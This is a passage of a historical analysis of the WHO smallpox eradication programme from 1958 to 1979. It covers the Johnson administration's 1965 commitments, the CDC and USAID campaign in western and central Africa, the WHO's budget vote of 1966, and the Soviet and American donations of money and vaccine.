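Candau therefore had reason to be wary of promising to eradicate another disease. A special smallpox budget would have made the WHO chiefly responsible for a second eradication campaign while the first was in trouble, and another failure would have damaged its credibility further. Candau also risked having a budget rejected for the first time, because the industrialised countries paid most of the regular budget and disliked large increases.

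Candau also doubted that eradication was possible. WHO staff considered the 80 per cent vaccination target essential, and he knew from working in Brazil that nobody could reach it across the Amazon region. In January 1964 the WHO's first expert committee on smallpox made the task look harder still by recommending a target of 100 per cent, because parts of India still had smallpox after recording vaccinations equal to more than 80 per cent of their population. But studies in India had already found that vaccinators were falsifying reports and vaccinating the same people repeatedly. True coverage was much lower than the records showed, so these areas were poor evidence that 80 per cent was too low.

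Candau's objection was reasonable if eradication depended on vaccinating nearly everyone. The committee's report gave him no reason to doubt that it did, because it did not discuss the WHO's later approach of tracing cases and containing outbreaks.

Candau's colleagues Donald Henderson and Isao Arita remembered his attitude differently, as Bhattacharya and Campani show by comparing their memoirs. Henderson portrays Candau as working behind the scenes against the programme. Arita, who eventually succeeded Henderson as head of the smallpox unit, describes Candau defending eradication before the Executive Board in 1966. Both accounts may be right. According to the official history, which Henderson and Arita both helped to write, Candau privately told his regional directors that year that he doubted eradication was feasible. Yet early in 1965 he had let Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak head of the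 communicable diseases division, persuade him to create a separate Smallpox Eradication Unit, which consisted of Arita and a secretary.

### How much did these years achieve?

Bhattacharya and Campani argue that work between 1958 and 1967 gave the later smallpox campaign its diplomatic and legal foundation, along with evidence that eradication could succeed. They reject the view that eradication gained strength only after the United States took it up, and they think the official history gives too much attention to WHO staff and to the years after 1967.

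Early projects in South Asia showed governments what mass vaccination involved, and WHO officials could cite them when asking for more support. India tested vaccination campaigns in one district of each state in 1960 and 1961, then used the results to justify its national programme. In East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, health workers spent eight months vaccinating people in the districts of Comilla and Faridpur, which had a combined population of 7.6 million. Pakistan launched a national campaign in November 1961.

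The legal part of the argument is weaker. Bhattacharya and Campani say that the Assembly's resolutions created "a legally binding agreement", and cite the case of a South Korean vaccine specialist. The Lister Institute in London was reluctant to train the specialist, but eventually offered a place from February 1959 after WHO officials obtained favourable expert assessments. At that point the Assembly had commissioned only a study, and even its later resolution did not bind governments. The officials seem to have succeeded through persistence and good evidence, and the 1958 resolution gave them a useful argument.

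Bhattacharya and Campani also write that in 1963 the WHO released funds to set up smallpox units in its regional offices, modelled on the one at headquarters. But they say the headquarters unit was created in 1965.

The two accounts differ less than this dispute suggests on how many countries ended smallpox. The official history concedes that governments achieved more between 1959 and 1964 than WHO headquarters realised. Malaysia stopped transmission in 1960 and Thailand in 1962, both after intensive vaccination campaigns, and Iran stopped it in 1963. Mauritania stopped it in 1962 and Senegal in 1963, after health workers in both countries had used freeze-dried vaccine from France. The WHO knew so little about these successes that Candau's reports were probably too pessimistic. China's success would have been the most encouraging example, but the WHO had no proof of it until 1978.

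These gains show that eradication was feasible, but they are weaker evidence that the WHO's programme was working. Cambodia, Vietnam and Iraq had their last endemic cases in 1959, too soon for the Assembly's vote to have made much difference. Somalia stopped transmission in 1962 without a special campaign. Several successes also proved temporary. Smallpox returned to Peru from Brazil in 1963, and the Central African Republic, Congo and Gabon had new epidemics in 1961 and 1962. Brazil started a national campaign in January 1962 to vaccinate 80 per cent of its people in five years, but a later review found that only three states had reached the target.

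Bhattacharya and Campani are more convincing about diplomacy. From 1959 Candau had to report on smallpox to every Assembly, which gave dissatisfied governments a regular chance to press him. The official history credits persistent Soviet advocacy with keeping other members interested. By 1964 this pressure had led to a demand for a comprehensive plan, which Candau presented in May 1965. He put the total cost at $80 million, including $28 million from international sources. The delegates declared eradication "one of the major objectives of the Organization", but again voted no special funds for it.

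## Why did the Johnson administration commit the United States in 1965?

President Lyndon Johnson's administration made two commitments to smallpox eradication in 1965. On 18 May it promised to help rid the world of the disease by 1975, but did not say how much money it would provide. On 23 November it announced a vaccination programme for 18 countries in western and central Africa. The May promise came out of a search for good news about international cooperation. The African programme began as a scheme against measles.

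### American experts turn to smallpox

In 1962, as malaria eradication ran into trouble, James Watt asked fellow members of the American Public Health Association which disease the United States should help to eradicate next. Watt directed the Office of International Health at the US Public Health Service. Several people suggested smallpox. James Perkins, head of the National Tuberculosis Association, thought smallpox could "almost certainly" be eradicated and malaria only "perhaps". He added that nobody had ever eradicated an infectious disease on purpose, and that it would be "a salutary thing to prove just once" that people could. Manela takes these opinions from two letters and presents them as the views of two experts, but his notes attribute both letters to Perkins. A third document he cites, a memorandum by T. Aidan Cockburn, also ranked smallpox first. This is rather thin evidence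 for the professional consensus he describes, although the WHO's troubles with malaria make such a consensus believable.

The Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta, the branch of the Public Health Service that helped American states with epidemics, became interested for more practical reasons. *CDC and The Smallpox Crusade* (Ogden, 1987) describes how CDC's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, told J. Donald Millar, a young doctor who had never seen a case, to "keep an eye on smallpox" in 1961. Soon afterwards a fourteen-year-old boy with smallpox flew from Brazil to New York and took a train to Toronto, and CDC put more than 1,000 people under surveillance. By 1963 Millar had a smallpox unit with four other doctors and reported to Donald Henderson, who had not yet joined the WHO.

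The unit spent much of its time testing the jet injector, a device that forces vaccine into the skin under high pressure without a needle. One operator could vaccinate as many as 1,000 people an hour. Aaron Ismach, a civilian working for the US Army, designed a nozzle that delivered smallpox vaccine at the right depth, and then a foot-powered model for places without electricity. Early in 1965 Millar's team tried it in the Brazilian Amazon. A campaign with jet injectors needed far fewer workers than one using the usual methods and cost a third as much.

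CDC's plans at this stage concerned Latin America. It had calculated that Brazil was by far the most likely source of smallpox imported into the United States. In November 1964 its acting director, David Sencer, sent the Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, an outline for eradicating smallpox from the Americas by 1970.

### International Cooperation Year and the promise of May 1965

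The United Nations designated 1965, its twentieth anniversary, as International Cooperation Year. In a speech on 10 June 1964, Johnson said he would dedicate the year to "finding new techniques for making man's knowledge serve man's welfare". He mentioned American measles vaccination in western Africa and promised to do more against disease on every continent. He then appointed Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, to lead a cabinet-level committee, which spent much of 1965 preparing a White House conference on international cooperation. A VOA profile of Henderson (2009) likewise describes Johnson as wanting a way to involve the United States in the UN.

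The WHO chose vigilance against smallpox as the theme for World Health Day on 7 April 1965, because travellers had brought the disease into Europe several times in 1962 and 1963. Watt and his colleague Benjamin Blood proposed that Johnson use the day to commit the United States to global eradication, arguing that eradication would remove the need for vigilance.

Historians disagree about whether the White House acted on this proposal. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the official history's chapter on these years, reports that "no action was taken". Manela writes that the White House agreed and released a statement drafted in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, with only minor changes. He has the better evidence, since he cites White House correspondence and the official history gives no source. But one of the two letters he cites is undated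 and the other is from 12 March, so they are better evidence that the White House approved a statement than that it released one. For the May promise, he cites the press release itself.

The two accounts can probably both be right. Manela calls the April statement "vague in its terms" and describes it as expressing support for the WHO's campaign, but Blood and Watt had wanted a commitment. If the statement offered support without a commitment, the official history could fairly say that the proposal had failed. In both accounts, the first definite promise came in May.

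Blood and Watt tried again before the World Health Assembly's debate on smallpox that month, and this time they persuaded Johnson's staff. Ogden instead credits Public Health Service staff led by Henderson. The official history credits Blood and Watt, and its version is more likely because Henderson co-wrote it and had reason to mention any part he had played.

Johnson's statement came out on 18 May, while the Assembly was meeting in Geneva. He warned that no country was safe while any other still had smallpox. He called the technical problems of eradication "minimal" and said governments could solve the administrative ones by cooperating. The United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

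The White House offered modest practical help. It spoke of sending staff and other resources to the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, and of helping developing countries set up vaccine laboratories. It did not mention a campaign in Africa, and American delegates in Geneva were still opposing a special WHO budget for smallpox.

Even so, the president's public promise was useful to people who wanted eradication. The American delegation reported that the Assembly had shown "keen interest", and the WHO's deputy director-general congratulated the delegation on the timing. Four days after the announcement, the US embassy in Togo suggested adding smallpox vaccination to health programmes the United States already supported, as a way of "dramatizing" the president's pledge.

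### How a measles scheme became a smallpox programme

One of those programmes had begun with Paul Lambin, the health minister of Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Measles was the childhood disease people in the region feared most, and it killed at least one in twenty children who caught it. Lambin learned of a new American measles vaccine on a visit to the US National Institutes of Health in 1960 and proposed a trial in his country. American doctors wanted to know whether the vaccine was safe for African children, and in 1961 they tested it successfully on 600 of them. Lambin then asked for enough to vaccinate every young child in the country. According to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the official history, health workers vaccinated 731,548 children between November 1962 and March 1963, and measles declined sharply.

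Neighbouring governments asked for the same help. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) agreed to supply six more countries and set aside about $1.5 million in 1964. The work went badly because the vaccine needed refrigeration, the injectors broke down, and nobody nearby had parts for the American trucks. Lawrence Altman, a CDC doctor whom USAID had asked to observe for six weeks, stayed for six months trying to restore order.

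USAID nevertheless kept expanding the scheme. In June 1965 the vaccine's manufacturer brought Lambin to the United States on a tour. He impressed USAID's director, who asked for a plan to cover 16 countries. The agency then asked CDC to lend it nine epidemiologists for four to six months each.

Manela describes Lambin's role differently. He writes that Lambin heard of Johnson's promise at the Assembly and discussed it with USAID in July, which helped convince its staff that developing countries wanted smallpox eradication. Lambin may well have raised the subject, but Upper Volta had reported only eight cases of smallpox in 1964, and the plan that followed his tour was for measles. When the Americans later offered a programme for both diseases, the head of the country's disease control service at first refused to endorse it because he did not believe anyone could eradicate smallpox.

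USAID's request gave CDC a reason to examine the scheme, and Henderson, who would have to supply most of the epidemiologists, did not like it. USAID planned to vaccinate children aged six months to six years in a quarter of each country every year for four years, then leave the governments to vaccinate newborn children themselves. Measles vaccine cost more than a dollar a dose, and few of these governments could afford even yellow fever vaccine at a tenth of the price. Nearly all measles cases in Africa were in young children, so within three or four years enough unprotected children would be born for the disease to return to its old level, and parents who had come to expect the vaccine would no longer have it.

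CDC could not simply refuse, because the United States had already promised measles vaccine to 11 countries. In July, CDC proposed instead that USAID pay for smallpox eradication across all of western and central Africa, with measles vaccination alongside it. Smallpox vaccination could produce a lasting result, since a region free of the disease would only have to deal with occasional imported cases. CDC could also now point to the president's promise.

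USAID agreed to tackle both smallpox and measles in its 16 countries but resisted adding Nigeria and Ghana, which had more people than the 16 combined. Nigeria alone reported nearly three-quarters of the region's smallpox cases in 1965, so if the programme had left it out, travellers would have repeatedly carried the disease back into the other countries. In a memorandum of 19 July, USAID staff explained that in most of the 16 they wanted "a modest demonstration of US interest and presence" without spending much money or sending many people.

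CDC submitted its full plan for 18 countries on 20 August. USAID hoped the WHO or another donor would take on Nigeria and Ghana, but WHO officials who came to Washington said they had no money for this. USAID postponed its decision four times. On 10 November Henderson and his colleague Henry Gelfand warned that the Public Health Service would withdraw its offer of staff unless USAID agreed to the whole plan by 15 November. Their position was strong because USAID had promised governments a measles programme and could not easily find the doctors elsewhere.

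The president's staff had also heard about the plan and supported it. On 23 November the White House announced campaigns "to protect 105 million people from smallpox and measles" in 18 African countries. Henderson and Gelfand were already on their way to a meeting of health ministers in Upper Volta and had left without knowing whether they would have anything to offer.

### Why did the White House agree?

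Manela argues that smallpox eradication was an inexpensive and uncontroversial way to display American goodwill while the Vietnam War was damaging the country's reputation in poorer nations. The display of goodwill is well documented, since Cleveland helped draft the May statement. The connection with Vietnam is more speculative. Johnson promised new health initiatives in June 1964, nine months before the first American combat troops landed in Vietnam, and Manela's account of the decision cites no official who linked the war to smallpox. The war may have made favourable publicity more valuable by the spring of 1965, but the administration was already seeking it before then.

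Low cost explains the May promise better than it explains the African programme. In May the White House committed itself to almost nothing. By November it was backing a plan for Africa that would cost about $7 million a year for five years. This was a small sum for the American government, but nearly three times what the WHO would spend on smallpox from its regular budget.

CDC staff worried that a traveller would bring smallpox back to the United States, which they thought almost inevitable, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *A Pox on Smallpox*. On 20 May, two days after Johnson's statement, a woman from Ghana entered hospital in Washington with what looked like smallpox, and health officials traced and vaccinated more than 1,000 contacts before concluding that she had chickenpox. Her illness came too late to have prompted the statement, and it does not seem to have influenced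 USAID, which in July still wanted to leave Ghana out. If keeping smallpox out of the United States had been the main purpose, Brazil would have been the better place to start.

Officials also made an anti-communist argument, mainly to domestic audiences. To foreign audiences, Johnson presented international cooperation as a way to rise above the division between East and West. Manela contrasts this with an undated speech from the files of Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides, in which an administration official defended America's "worldwide offensive against disease". The official set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and appealed to self-interest. "The best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty," he said. He argued that medical aid could reach people behind "any Iron or Bamboo curtain" and keep America's allies healthy enough to resist communism.

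Manela concludes that the programme could be about transcending the Cold War for one audience and winning it for another. He adds that, on the second view, the Soviet Union would be helping to bring about its own defeat by working with the Americans on smallpox, though the official did not say this. The speech is good evidence of how the administration defended health aid to sceptical Americans, but it concerned such aid in general, so it is weak evidence of why the administration chose smallpox. The double message was still convenient for cooperation with the Soviet Union, because Americans who distrusted the Soviet government could support the same programme as those who wanted better relations with it.

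The historian Bob Reinhardt links the decision to the Great Society, Johnson's programme of federal spending against poverty and ill health in the United States. His article *The Global Great Society and the US commitment to smallpox eradication* (2010) treats the African campaign as part of an attempt to extend that programme to the rest of the world. The larger attempt "came to grief", but smallpox eradication succeeded. His book *The End of a Global Pox* (2015) connects eradication with American liberalism, Cold War ideology and the country's technological, medical and political power. *Bob H. Reinhardt* (2017), Imperato's review of the book, also stresses this exercise of power.

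In *The Fascinating Puzzlement over Smallpox Eradication* (2015), written for his publisher's blog, Reinhardt describes eradication as an effort to improve health and serve Cold War aims "by mastering the nonhuman natural world". He rejects the idea that people have mastered nature, but he credits the internationalism of Great Society liberals with making eradication possible.

This reading fits the White House well but USAID less well. Johnson's talk of making knowledge serve human welfare was Great Society language, and his staff approved smallpox eradication along with a series of other international health programmes. But many American aid officials in Africa disliked the programme because they believed health would improve by itself once economies grew. A former participant interviewed by Global Health Chronicles remembered that USAID was interested in measles, not smallpox eradication.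 The scheme also owed much to Lambin, who asked for the vaccine before Johnson was president.

The bargaining between CDC and USAID best explains why the Americans went to western Africa and why they insisted on Nigeria, since none of these motives accounts for either choice. *Western and Central Africa* concedes that the decision did not come from "a considered policy judgement" to support the WHO's global programme. Most of this history comes from people on CDC's side, and the two books are not independent, because Ogden had access to Henderson's draft chapters. But the memoranda of July and November 1965 support their account. The White House wanted a health initiative that would look generous, and a few officials in the Public Health Service made sure that it was smallpox eradication and that it was large enough to work.

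### The programme in Africa

CDC had 13 months to prepare, whereas USAID usually took about three years to start a programme. Training began in Atlanta in July 1966, and the WHO's Soviet adviser, Ivan Ladnyi, attended the first month. The American teams could not leave until Congress approved the money, which it did in September, and each African government signed an agreement. Nigeria had two military coups that year, and George Lythcott, the programme's regional director, spent six weeks in Lagos trying without success to reach the head of state. He then met the head of state's fiancée at a social function, explained the programme to her, and soon had the signature.

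The programme grew from 18 countries to 20. Congo-Brazzaville had no diplomatic relations with the United States, and USAID had not planned to include it. But it belonged to a health organisation of five central African countries, whose leaders said that either all five would take part or none would. USAID gave way and sent Congo-Brazzaville's supplies through the organisation. Equatorial Guinea joined after its independence in 1968. Mauritania broke off relations with the United States in 1967 over the Arab-Israeli war, and its American adviser had to leave. The WHO sent its own staff, and American vaccine continued to arrive through a similar regional body. Guinea's radical government had expelled the US Peace Corps, but it let CDC's advisers travel outside the capital.

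Work began in January 1967 and reached all the planned countries within a year. Teams of five or six people drove from village to village, vaccinating everyone against smallpox and young children against measles. On the floating reed islands of Lake Chad, pressing an injector's pedal pushed it through the surface, so the vaccinators put mats underneath.

In eastern Nigeria, William Foege and his colleagues faced outbreaks in December 1966 before most of their equipment had arrived. They used what vaccine they had on the people around each patient, and the outbreaks stopped within weeks. By June 1967 transmission in the region appeared to have ended, although they had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people. From the second half of 1968, most of the other countries with smallpox gave priority to finding and containing outbreaks. The WHO often cited this experience when it recommended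 the same approach elsewhere. However, the official history concludes that mass vaccination probably did more to end the disease in western Africa, because vaccinators had already reached more than half the population there when countries changed their priorities.

Every country except Nigeria had stopped transmission by September 1969, and Nigeria seemed to have stopped it too. In March 1970, as staff prepared to announce their success, a 14-year-old girl arrived at a Nigerian hospital with smallpox. Investigators traced her illness to a village where the disease had been spreading unnoticed since October 1969. They found more than 80 other cases in the area and in towns to the south. The last patient fell ill in May 1970, seven months earlier than the planners had predicted.

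By the end of 1972 health workers had given 153.5 million smallpox vaccinations and 28.2 million measles vaccinations. Much as CDC had feared, measles cases fell for a year in crowded cities and two years in thinly populated areas, then returned to their earlier level. USAID ended the programme on schedule that year, although the region's health ministers and all the American ambassadors there supported a proposal to continue with other vaccines.

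Ogden puts the American cost at $31 million, compared with an original estimate of $47 million. Measles accounted for about 40 per cent of the planned spending. CDC had expected the WHO to contribute $1.7 million a year for local costs such as petrol, which would have taken 70 per cent of the WHO's regular budget for smallpox. African governments paid most of these costs, and the WHO's share came to $1.1 million over six years.

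## Who paid for the intensified programme, and what did each superpower gain?

The American programme in western and central Africa did not cover Brazil, India, Indonesia and the other endemic countries, which had to find help elsewhere. Candau had been appealing for donations since 1958 and had received very little. In 1966 he asked the World Health Assembly for the money instead.

### Candau's request for a separate smallpox budget

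In September 1965 the WHO brought Donald Henderson to Geneva to help Arita and Raška write a ten-year plan. They budgeted for 1.79 billion vaccinations in 41 countries at about ten cents each, or roughly $180 million. The endemic countries would pay most of this, and the other $48.5 million would have to come from abroad, about a third of it from the WHO's regular budget. The request for 1967 was $2,415,000.

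In October 1965 Henderson and Arita warned Raška that more than half of the foreign money for supplies depended on voluntary gifts, which had so far been "negligible".

Candau divided his proposed budget for 1967 into two parts, one for the WHO's ordinary work and one only for smallpox. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* explains that this would make delegates, who had passed one resolution after another in favour of eradication, decide whether to pay for it. If they refused, they would show how little the resolutions meant, but the rest of the budget would be safe.

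In January 1966, WHO staff gave the Executive Board tables of what each government would pay. The official history compares three of these amounts with what those governments then thought they were spending each year on routine smallpox vaccination.

| Country | Extra payment to the WHO for smallpox, 1967 | Estimated yearly cost of routine vaccination at home | Payment as a percentage of that cost |
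|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $801,660 | $20,000,000 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | $165,210 | $650,000 | 25 |
| Czechoslovakia | $25,440 | $1,000,000 | 2.5 |

Eradication looked like a bargain for the United States and Czechoslovakia, and less obviously so for Britain. But as one participant pointed out during the debate, Britain had spent $3.8 million on outbreaks from imported smallpox in 1962 and 1963. That sum would have covered its extra payment for 23 years.

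The comparison makes eradication look somewhat cheaper than it was, because the payments covered only the WHO's part of the cost and governments had to keep vaccinating at home until the campaign succeeded. On the other hand, a later study showed that the American figure of $20 million was far too low.

The Board agreed in principle to recommend a separate smallpox budget. Most of its members thought $1 million was enough for the first year.

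### The vote of May 1966

Candau asked the Assembly for a budget of $51,515,000, including the full amount for smallpox. This was 21 per cent more than the WHO's original budget for 1966. Candau described it as a rise of 15.8 per cent because he included supplementary spending in the 1966 figure.

The countries that would pay most of the increase had few of the votes. In 1967 the United States paid the WHO $16.6 million, the Soviet Union $7.1 million, West Germany $3.5 million, Britain $3.4 million and France $2.9 million, which together made up about two-thirds of the budget. Another 52 countries each paid the minimum of $21,320, of which only about $1,000 was for smallpox. Those 52 countries provided about 2 per cent of the budget, but each had one vote, the same as the United States.

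E. J. Aujaleu of France argued that the WHO's budget should not grow faster than the economies of its main contributors, and that an increase of 5 or 6 per cent would have been more suitable. He proposed a budget ceiling of $50 million, with about $1 million for smallpox, so that the programme could start small and expand later. Canada, Italy, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported him.

The United States offered a compromise of $50.4 million, including $1.4 million for smallpox worldwide. The smallpox amount was less than the $1.7 million a year that CDC expected the WHO to spend on local costs in western and central Africa alone. Australia, Austria, Belgium, West Germany, Iraq, Japan, the Netherlands and Pakistan spoke in favour of the compromise.

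Nineteen developing countries supported Candau's full request, along with Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Delegates from western and central Africa were especially insistent. The United States had promised their governments a smallpox campaign six months earlier, and that promise helped create the support that defeated the US proposal.

A budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

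| Proposal | Total budget | For | Against | Abstentions | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50,000,000 | 18 | 66 | 17 | 56 |
| United States | $50,415,000 | 36 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Candau | $51,515,000 | 60 | 26 | 12 | 58 |

Candau's budget passed by the narrowest margin of any WHO budget until then. It would have failed if three of the countries that supported it, or five of those that abstained, had voted against it.

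The official history lists the speakers but not how each country voted. Developing countries must have provided most of the 60 votes, since few industrialised countries spoke for the full amount. Bhattacharya and Campani describe a majority made up of African, South American, Scandinavian and eastern European countries. The inclusion of eastern Europe is doubtful because, according to the official history, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania said they could not agree to the budget, and Yugoslavia wanted the full smallpox allocation only within the lower American ceiling. Bhattacharya and Campani may be describing the later discussion of the programme itself, which delegates generally supported once its budget was settled.

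The Soviet Union had reasons for its position, despite its years of complaints that the WHO was neglecting smallpox. The ceiling applied to the WHO's whole budget, of which the Soviet Union paid the second-largest share, and it preferred to help with vaccine. After the vote its delegate, Dmitry Venediktov, promised 25 million doses a year for three years. Venediktov later told Henderson, whose recollection Manela cites, that he could guarantee vaccine for only one year at a time. In a planned economy, however, factories would probably keep meeting a production quota once the government had set it.

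### From unspent money to shortages

The new smallpox budget was about ten times the previous year's, but it came to less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries. Some delegates had doubted that the WHO could spend this much in 1967, and it nearly failed to. Its South-East Asia office spent only $295,281 of its $815,030 allocation, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. Late in the year, the regional director agreed to release the rest. Some of it went to other regions, and some was spent on jet injectors and bifurcated needles, cheap two-pronged needles that used much less vaccine than older methods.

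By February 1969 most countries had started work, and Henderson was writing that "the honeymoon is over with respect to finances". The WHO rarely moved money between regions. In 1970 Henderson's staff calculated that the Americas could use at most $300,000 of the $569,000 planned for the following year. The regional director accepted the figures but wanted to spend the rest on malaria, and Candau left the allocation unchanged. From 1972 the WHO stopped reserving a specific sum for smallpox, so each regional director could decide how much to spend on it.

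Fundraising remained difficult even as the programme succeeded. In January 1975 Henderson complained that the WHO had cut its smallpox allocations by 29 per cent while asking governments for special donations. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, he had no money to continue the work there beyond April or May. According to the official history, the smallpox staff had to appeal personally, and often repeatedly, for each large gift.

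The two superpowers mattered most as donors in the early years. Between 1967 and 1970, bilateral aid, mainly from the United States and the Soviet Union, covered more than half of international spending. This aid declined after smallpox ended in western Africa and India began making more of its own vaccine. When the campaign in Asia ran into trouble, Sweden gave more than $9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, and joined Norway and Denmark in giving over $5 million for Bangladesh. The United States became a large donor again in Ethiopia, where it gave nearly $2 million for helicopters and $3 million in other aid.

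### The final accounts

International spending from 1967 to 1979 came to about $98 million, twice the original forecast, which had made no allowance for inflation.

| Source of money, 1967–1979 | Amount (millions of US dollars) |
|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 |
| WHO voluntary fund | 37.6 |
| Bilateral aid | 24.3 |
| Other UN bodies | 2.5 |
| International total | 98.0 |
| Endemic countries' own spending | about 200 |

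The endemic countries paid about two-thirds of the cost, an estimate based on accounts from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and on less complete information from elsewhere. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* repeats the main cost figures but cautions that the data behind them are limited.

The United States was the largest donor and Sweden the second largest. The official accounts list no cash from the Soviet Union.

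| Donor, 1967–1979 (millions of US dollars) | Cash to the WHO fund | Goods to the WHO fund | Bilateral aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.3 | 1.3 | 17.4 | 25.0 |
| Sweden | 15.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 15.7 |
| Soviet Union | 0 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

The American total is lower than Ogden's figure of $31 million for the African programme alone, probably because his figure includes measles vaccination.

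These totals also leave out what each government paid through the WHO's regular budget. If the 1967 proportions had held throughout, those payments would add about $11 million to the United States' total and nearly $5 million to the Soviet Union's.

The Soviet total is probably too low for two other reasons. It excludes everything the Soviet Union gave before 1967, and it depends on vaccine prices that donors set themselves. The Soviet gifts to the WHO fund work out at no more than about $14.50 per thousand doses, whereas industrialised countries spent an estimated $30 to $40 to make that many in the early 1970s. If the Soviet Union priced its bilateral gifts similarly, its $8.8 million of aid would be worth about $18 million to $24 million at those production costs, close to the American total. However, nobody knows what the vaccine cost Soviet laboratories to make.

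Manela writes that the United States provided "much of the funding" and the Soviet Union most of the vaccine. This is a fair description of the foreign aid, but American gifts made up only about 8 per cent of all spending on the campaign. Sweden gave the WHO more than twice as much cash as the United States did.

### How much did eradication save?

Most estimates of American savings begin with Sencer and Axnick's finding that protection against smallpox cost the country $150 million in 1968. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, vaccination accounted for $92.8 million of this, more than four times the whole amount in the 1966 comparison. Lost working time cost $41.7 million, and checks on travellers and delays to ships cost $14.5 million. The total is a cost to American society as a whole, so the government would not have saved all of it.

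At this rate, the United States would have recovered its $25 million in about two months, or three if its regular WHO payments are included. The official history instead cites a 1985 estimate by Brilliant that the country saves the total of its contributions every 26 days, but does not explain his calculation. Recovering the $25 million in the accounts in 26 days would require savings of about $350 million a year. American prices roughly tripled between 1968 and 1985, so Brilliant may have adjusted the savings for inflation but not the contributions. Two or three months is the safer estimate, and it is still a remarkable return.

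There is no comparable estimate for the Soviet Union. The official history, published in 1988, reports only one comprehensive study of these costs in an industrialised country, the American one. For the others it uses a rough figure of 25 cents a person, which would put Soviet spending at nearly $60 million a year for a population of about 235 million. The Soviet Union would then have recovered its contributions within about six months of ending these precautions, even with its vaccine valued at the higher production costs. But this is only a guess, since Soviet wages and medical costs were very different from American ones. The Soviet Union also benefited, as the United States did not, from an end to cases from Afghanistan and Iran.

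Endemic countries gained far more than either superpower. Ramaiah estimated that caring for a smallpox patient in India cost $2.85, or about $12 million for all patients in 1967. He also calculated that each person who died would have earned, on average, about $825 more than they consumed over a lifetime, a loss of some $700 million for the year. The official history reached its figure of more than $1 billion by extending his results to the rest of the developing world. Only about $70 million of that was actual spending by governments and families on vaccination and patient care. Even that was more than three times the campaign's average yearly cost of $23 million.

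### Political returns

The political gains are harder to measure. According to the official accounts, 70 per cent of the American contribution and 60 per cent of the Soviet one went directly to other governments, which let each superpower choose the recipients and take the credit. Manela reports that Henderson also took care to credit the Soviet Union with starting the programme.

Neither country seems to have gained much fame from the campaign. The WHO hired a public information officer, many countries issued commemorative stamps, and *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest* ran articles. Yet well-read people kept telling the smallpox staff that hardly anyone knew what the programme had achieved.

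## How much vaccine did the Soviet Union give, to whom and of what quality?

The Soviet Union gave freeze-dried vaccine instead of cash. Most of it went directly to other governments, and the rest went to the WHO, which sent it to countries that asked for it.

### Counting the doses

The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses under bilateral agreements between 1958 and 1979, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, and the United States gave more than 190 million. The figures for vaccine given to the WHO come from another chapter of the official history, *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*.

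| Gifts of vaccine (millions of doses) | Soviet Union | United States | All donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral, 1958–79 | over 1,400 | over 190 | about 1,590 |
| Through the WHO, 1958–66 | 25 | 0 | 47 |
| Through the WHO, 1967–84 | 298 | 2.4 | 465 |
| Total | about 1,720 | about 190 | about 2,100 |

By these figures, the Soviet Union gave nine times as much vaccine as the United States. Canada was the second-largest donor to the WHO after 1966, with 41 million doses, and Iran was third with 26 million.

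The Soviet total may be too high, because the 1.4 billion figure could cover either bilateral gifts alone or all Soviet gifts. The second reading fits the financial accounts better. The Soviet Union gave about 700 million bilateral doses between 1961 and 1966, so if all 1.4 billion were bilateral, it gave roughly another 700 million between 1967 and 1979. The accounts value Soviet bilateral aid in those later years at $5.3 million, which would be about 0.75 cents a dose, whereas donors valued most vaccine at 1 to 1.6 cents. If the 1.4 billion includes gifts through the WHO, the later bilateral gifts fall to about 425 million doses at 1.2 cents each, close to the price the Soviet government had used in 1958. This is only weak evidence, since donors chose their own prices. The Soviet total was probably between 1.4 and 1.7 billion doses.

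### Did the Soviet Union supply most of the vaccine?

Manela writes that the eradication programme needed more than two billion doses and that only the Soviet Union had the factories to make that many. He cites two pages of the official history. The bilateral gifts on one page and the WHO donations on the other add up to 2.06 billion doses, so he seems to have mistaken the total of all gifts for the amount the programme needed.

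That total leaves out the vaccine that endemic countries made for themselves. It also combines bilateral gifts that began in 1958, nine years before the Intensified Programme, with WHO donations that ran from 1967 to 1984, four years after the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated. About 100 million of the WHO's doses went into a reserve and were never used against smallpox.

The claim is correct for donated vaccine. The Soviet Union gave about four-fifths of it, on either reading of the 1.4 billion figure. The claim is also correct for India before 1967. India made 21 million doses in 1966, when it was receiving roughly 100 million a year from the Soviet Union.

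The claim is probably wrong for the Intensified Programme. Between 1967 and 1977, India made about 800 million doses, Bangladesh 100 million (counted only from 1972) and Indonesia 80 million. The Soviet Union gave between 675 million and 950 million doses from 1967 to 1979. If only these three countries had made their own vaccine, the Soviet share of the supply would have been between a third and about two-fifths. The true share was lower, because Brazil, Burma, Kenya and others also made vaccine.

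How much lower is unclear. The official history puts production in the endemic regions at about 250 million doses a year by 1971, but India and Indonesia together made only 57 million that year. Either the larger figure includes a lot of vaccine from other countries, or it is too high.

The number of doses is also a poor guide to the number of people vaccinated. In 1968 the WHO introduced the bifurcated needle, which held a drop of vaccine between two prongs and used a quarter of the vaccine that older methods needed. Benjamin Rubin had invented it at the American company Wyeth Laboratories, which waived its royalties on needles made for the WHO. WHO staff went on counting a vial as 20 to 25 doses, although it could now protect up to 100 people. Vaccinators had to throw away whatever remained in an open vial at the end of the day, so the history suggests doubling the number of doses to estimate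 vaccinations. The needle therefore allowed later gifts of Soviet vaccine to protect about twice as many people.

### The figure of 450 million doses

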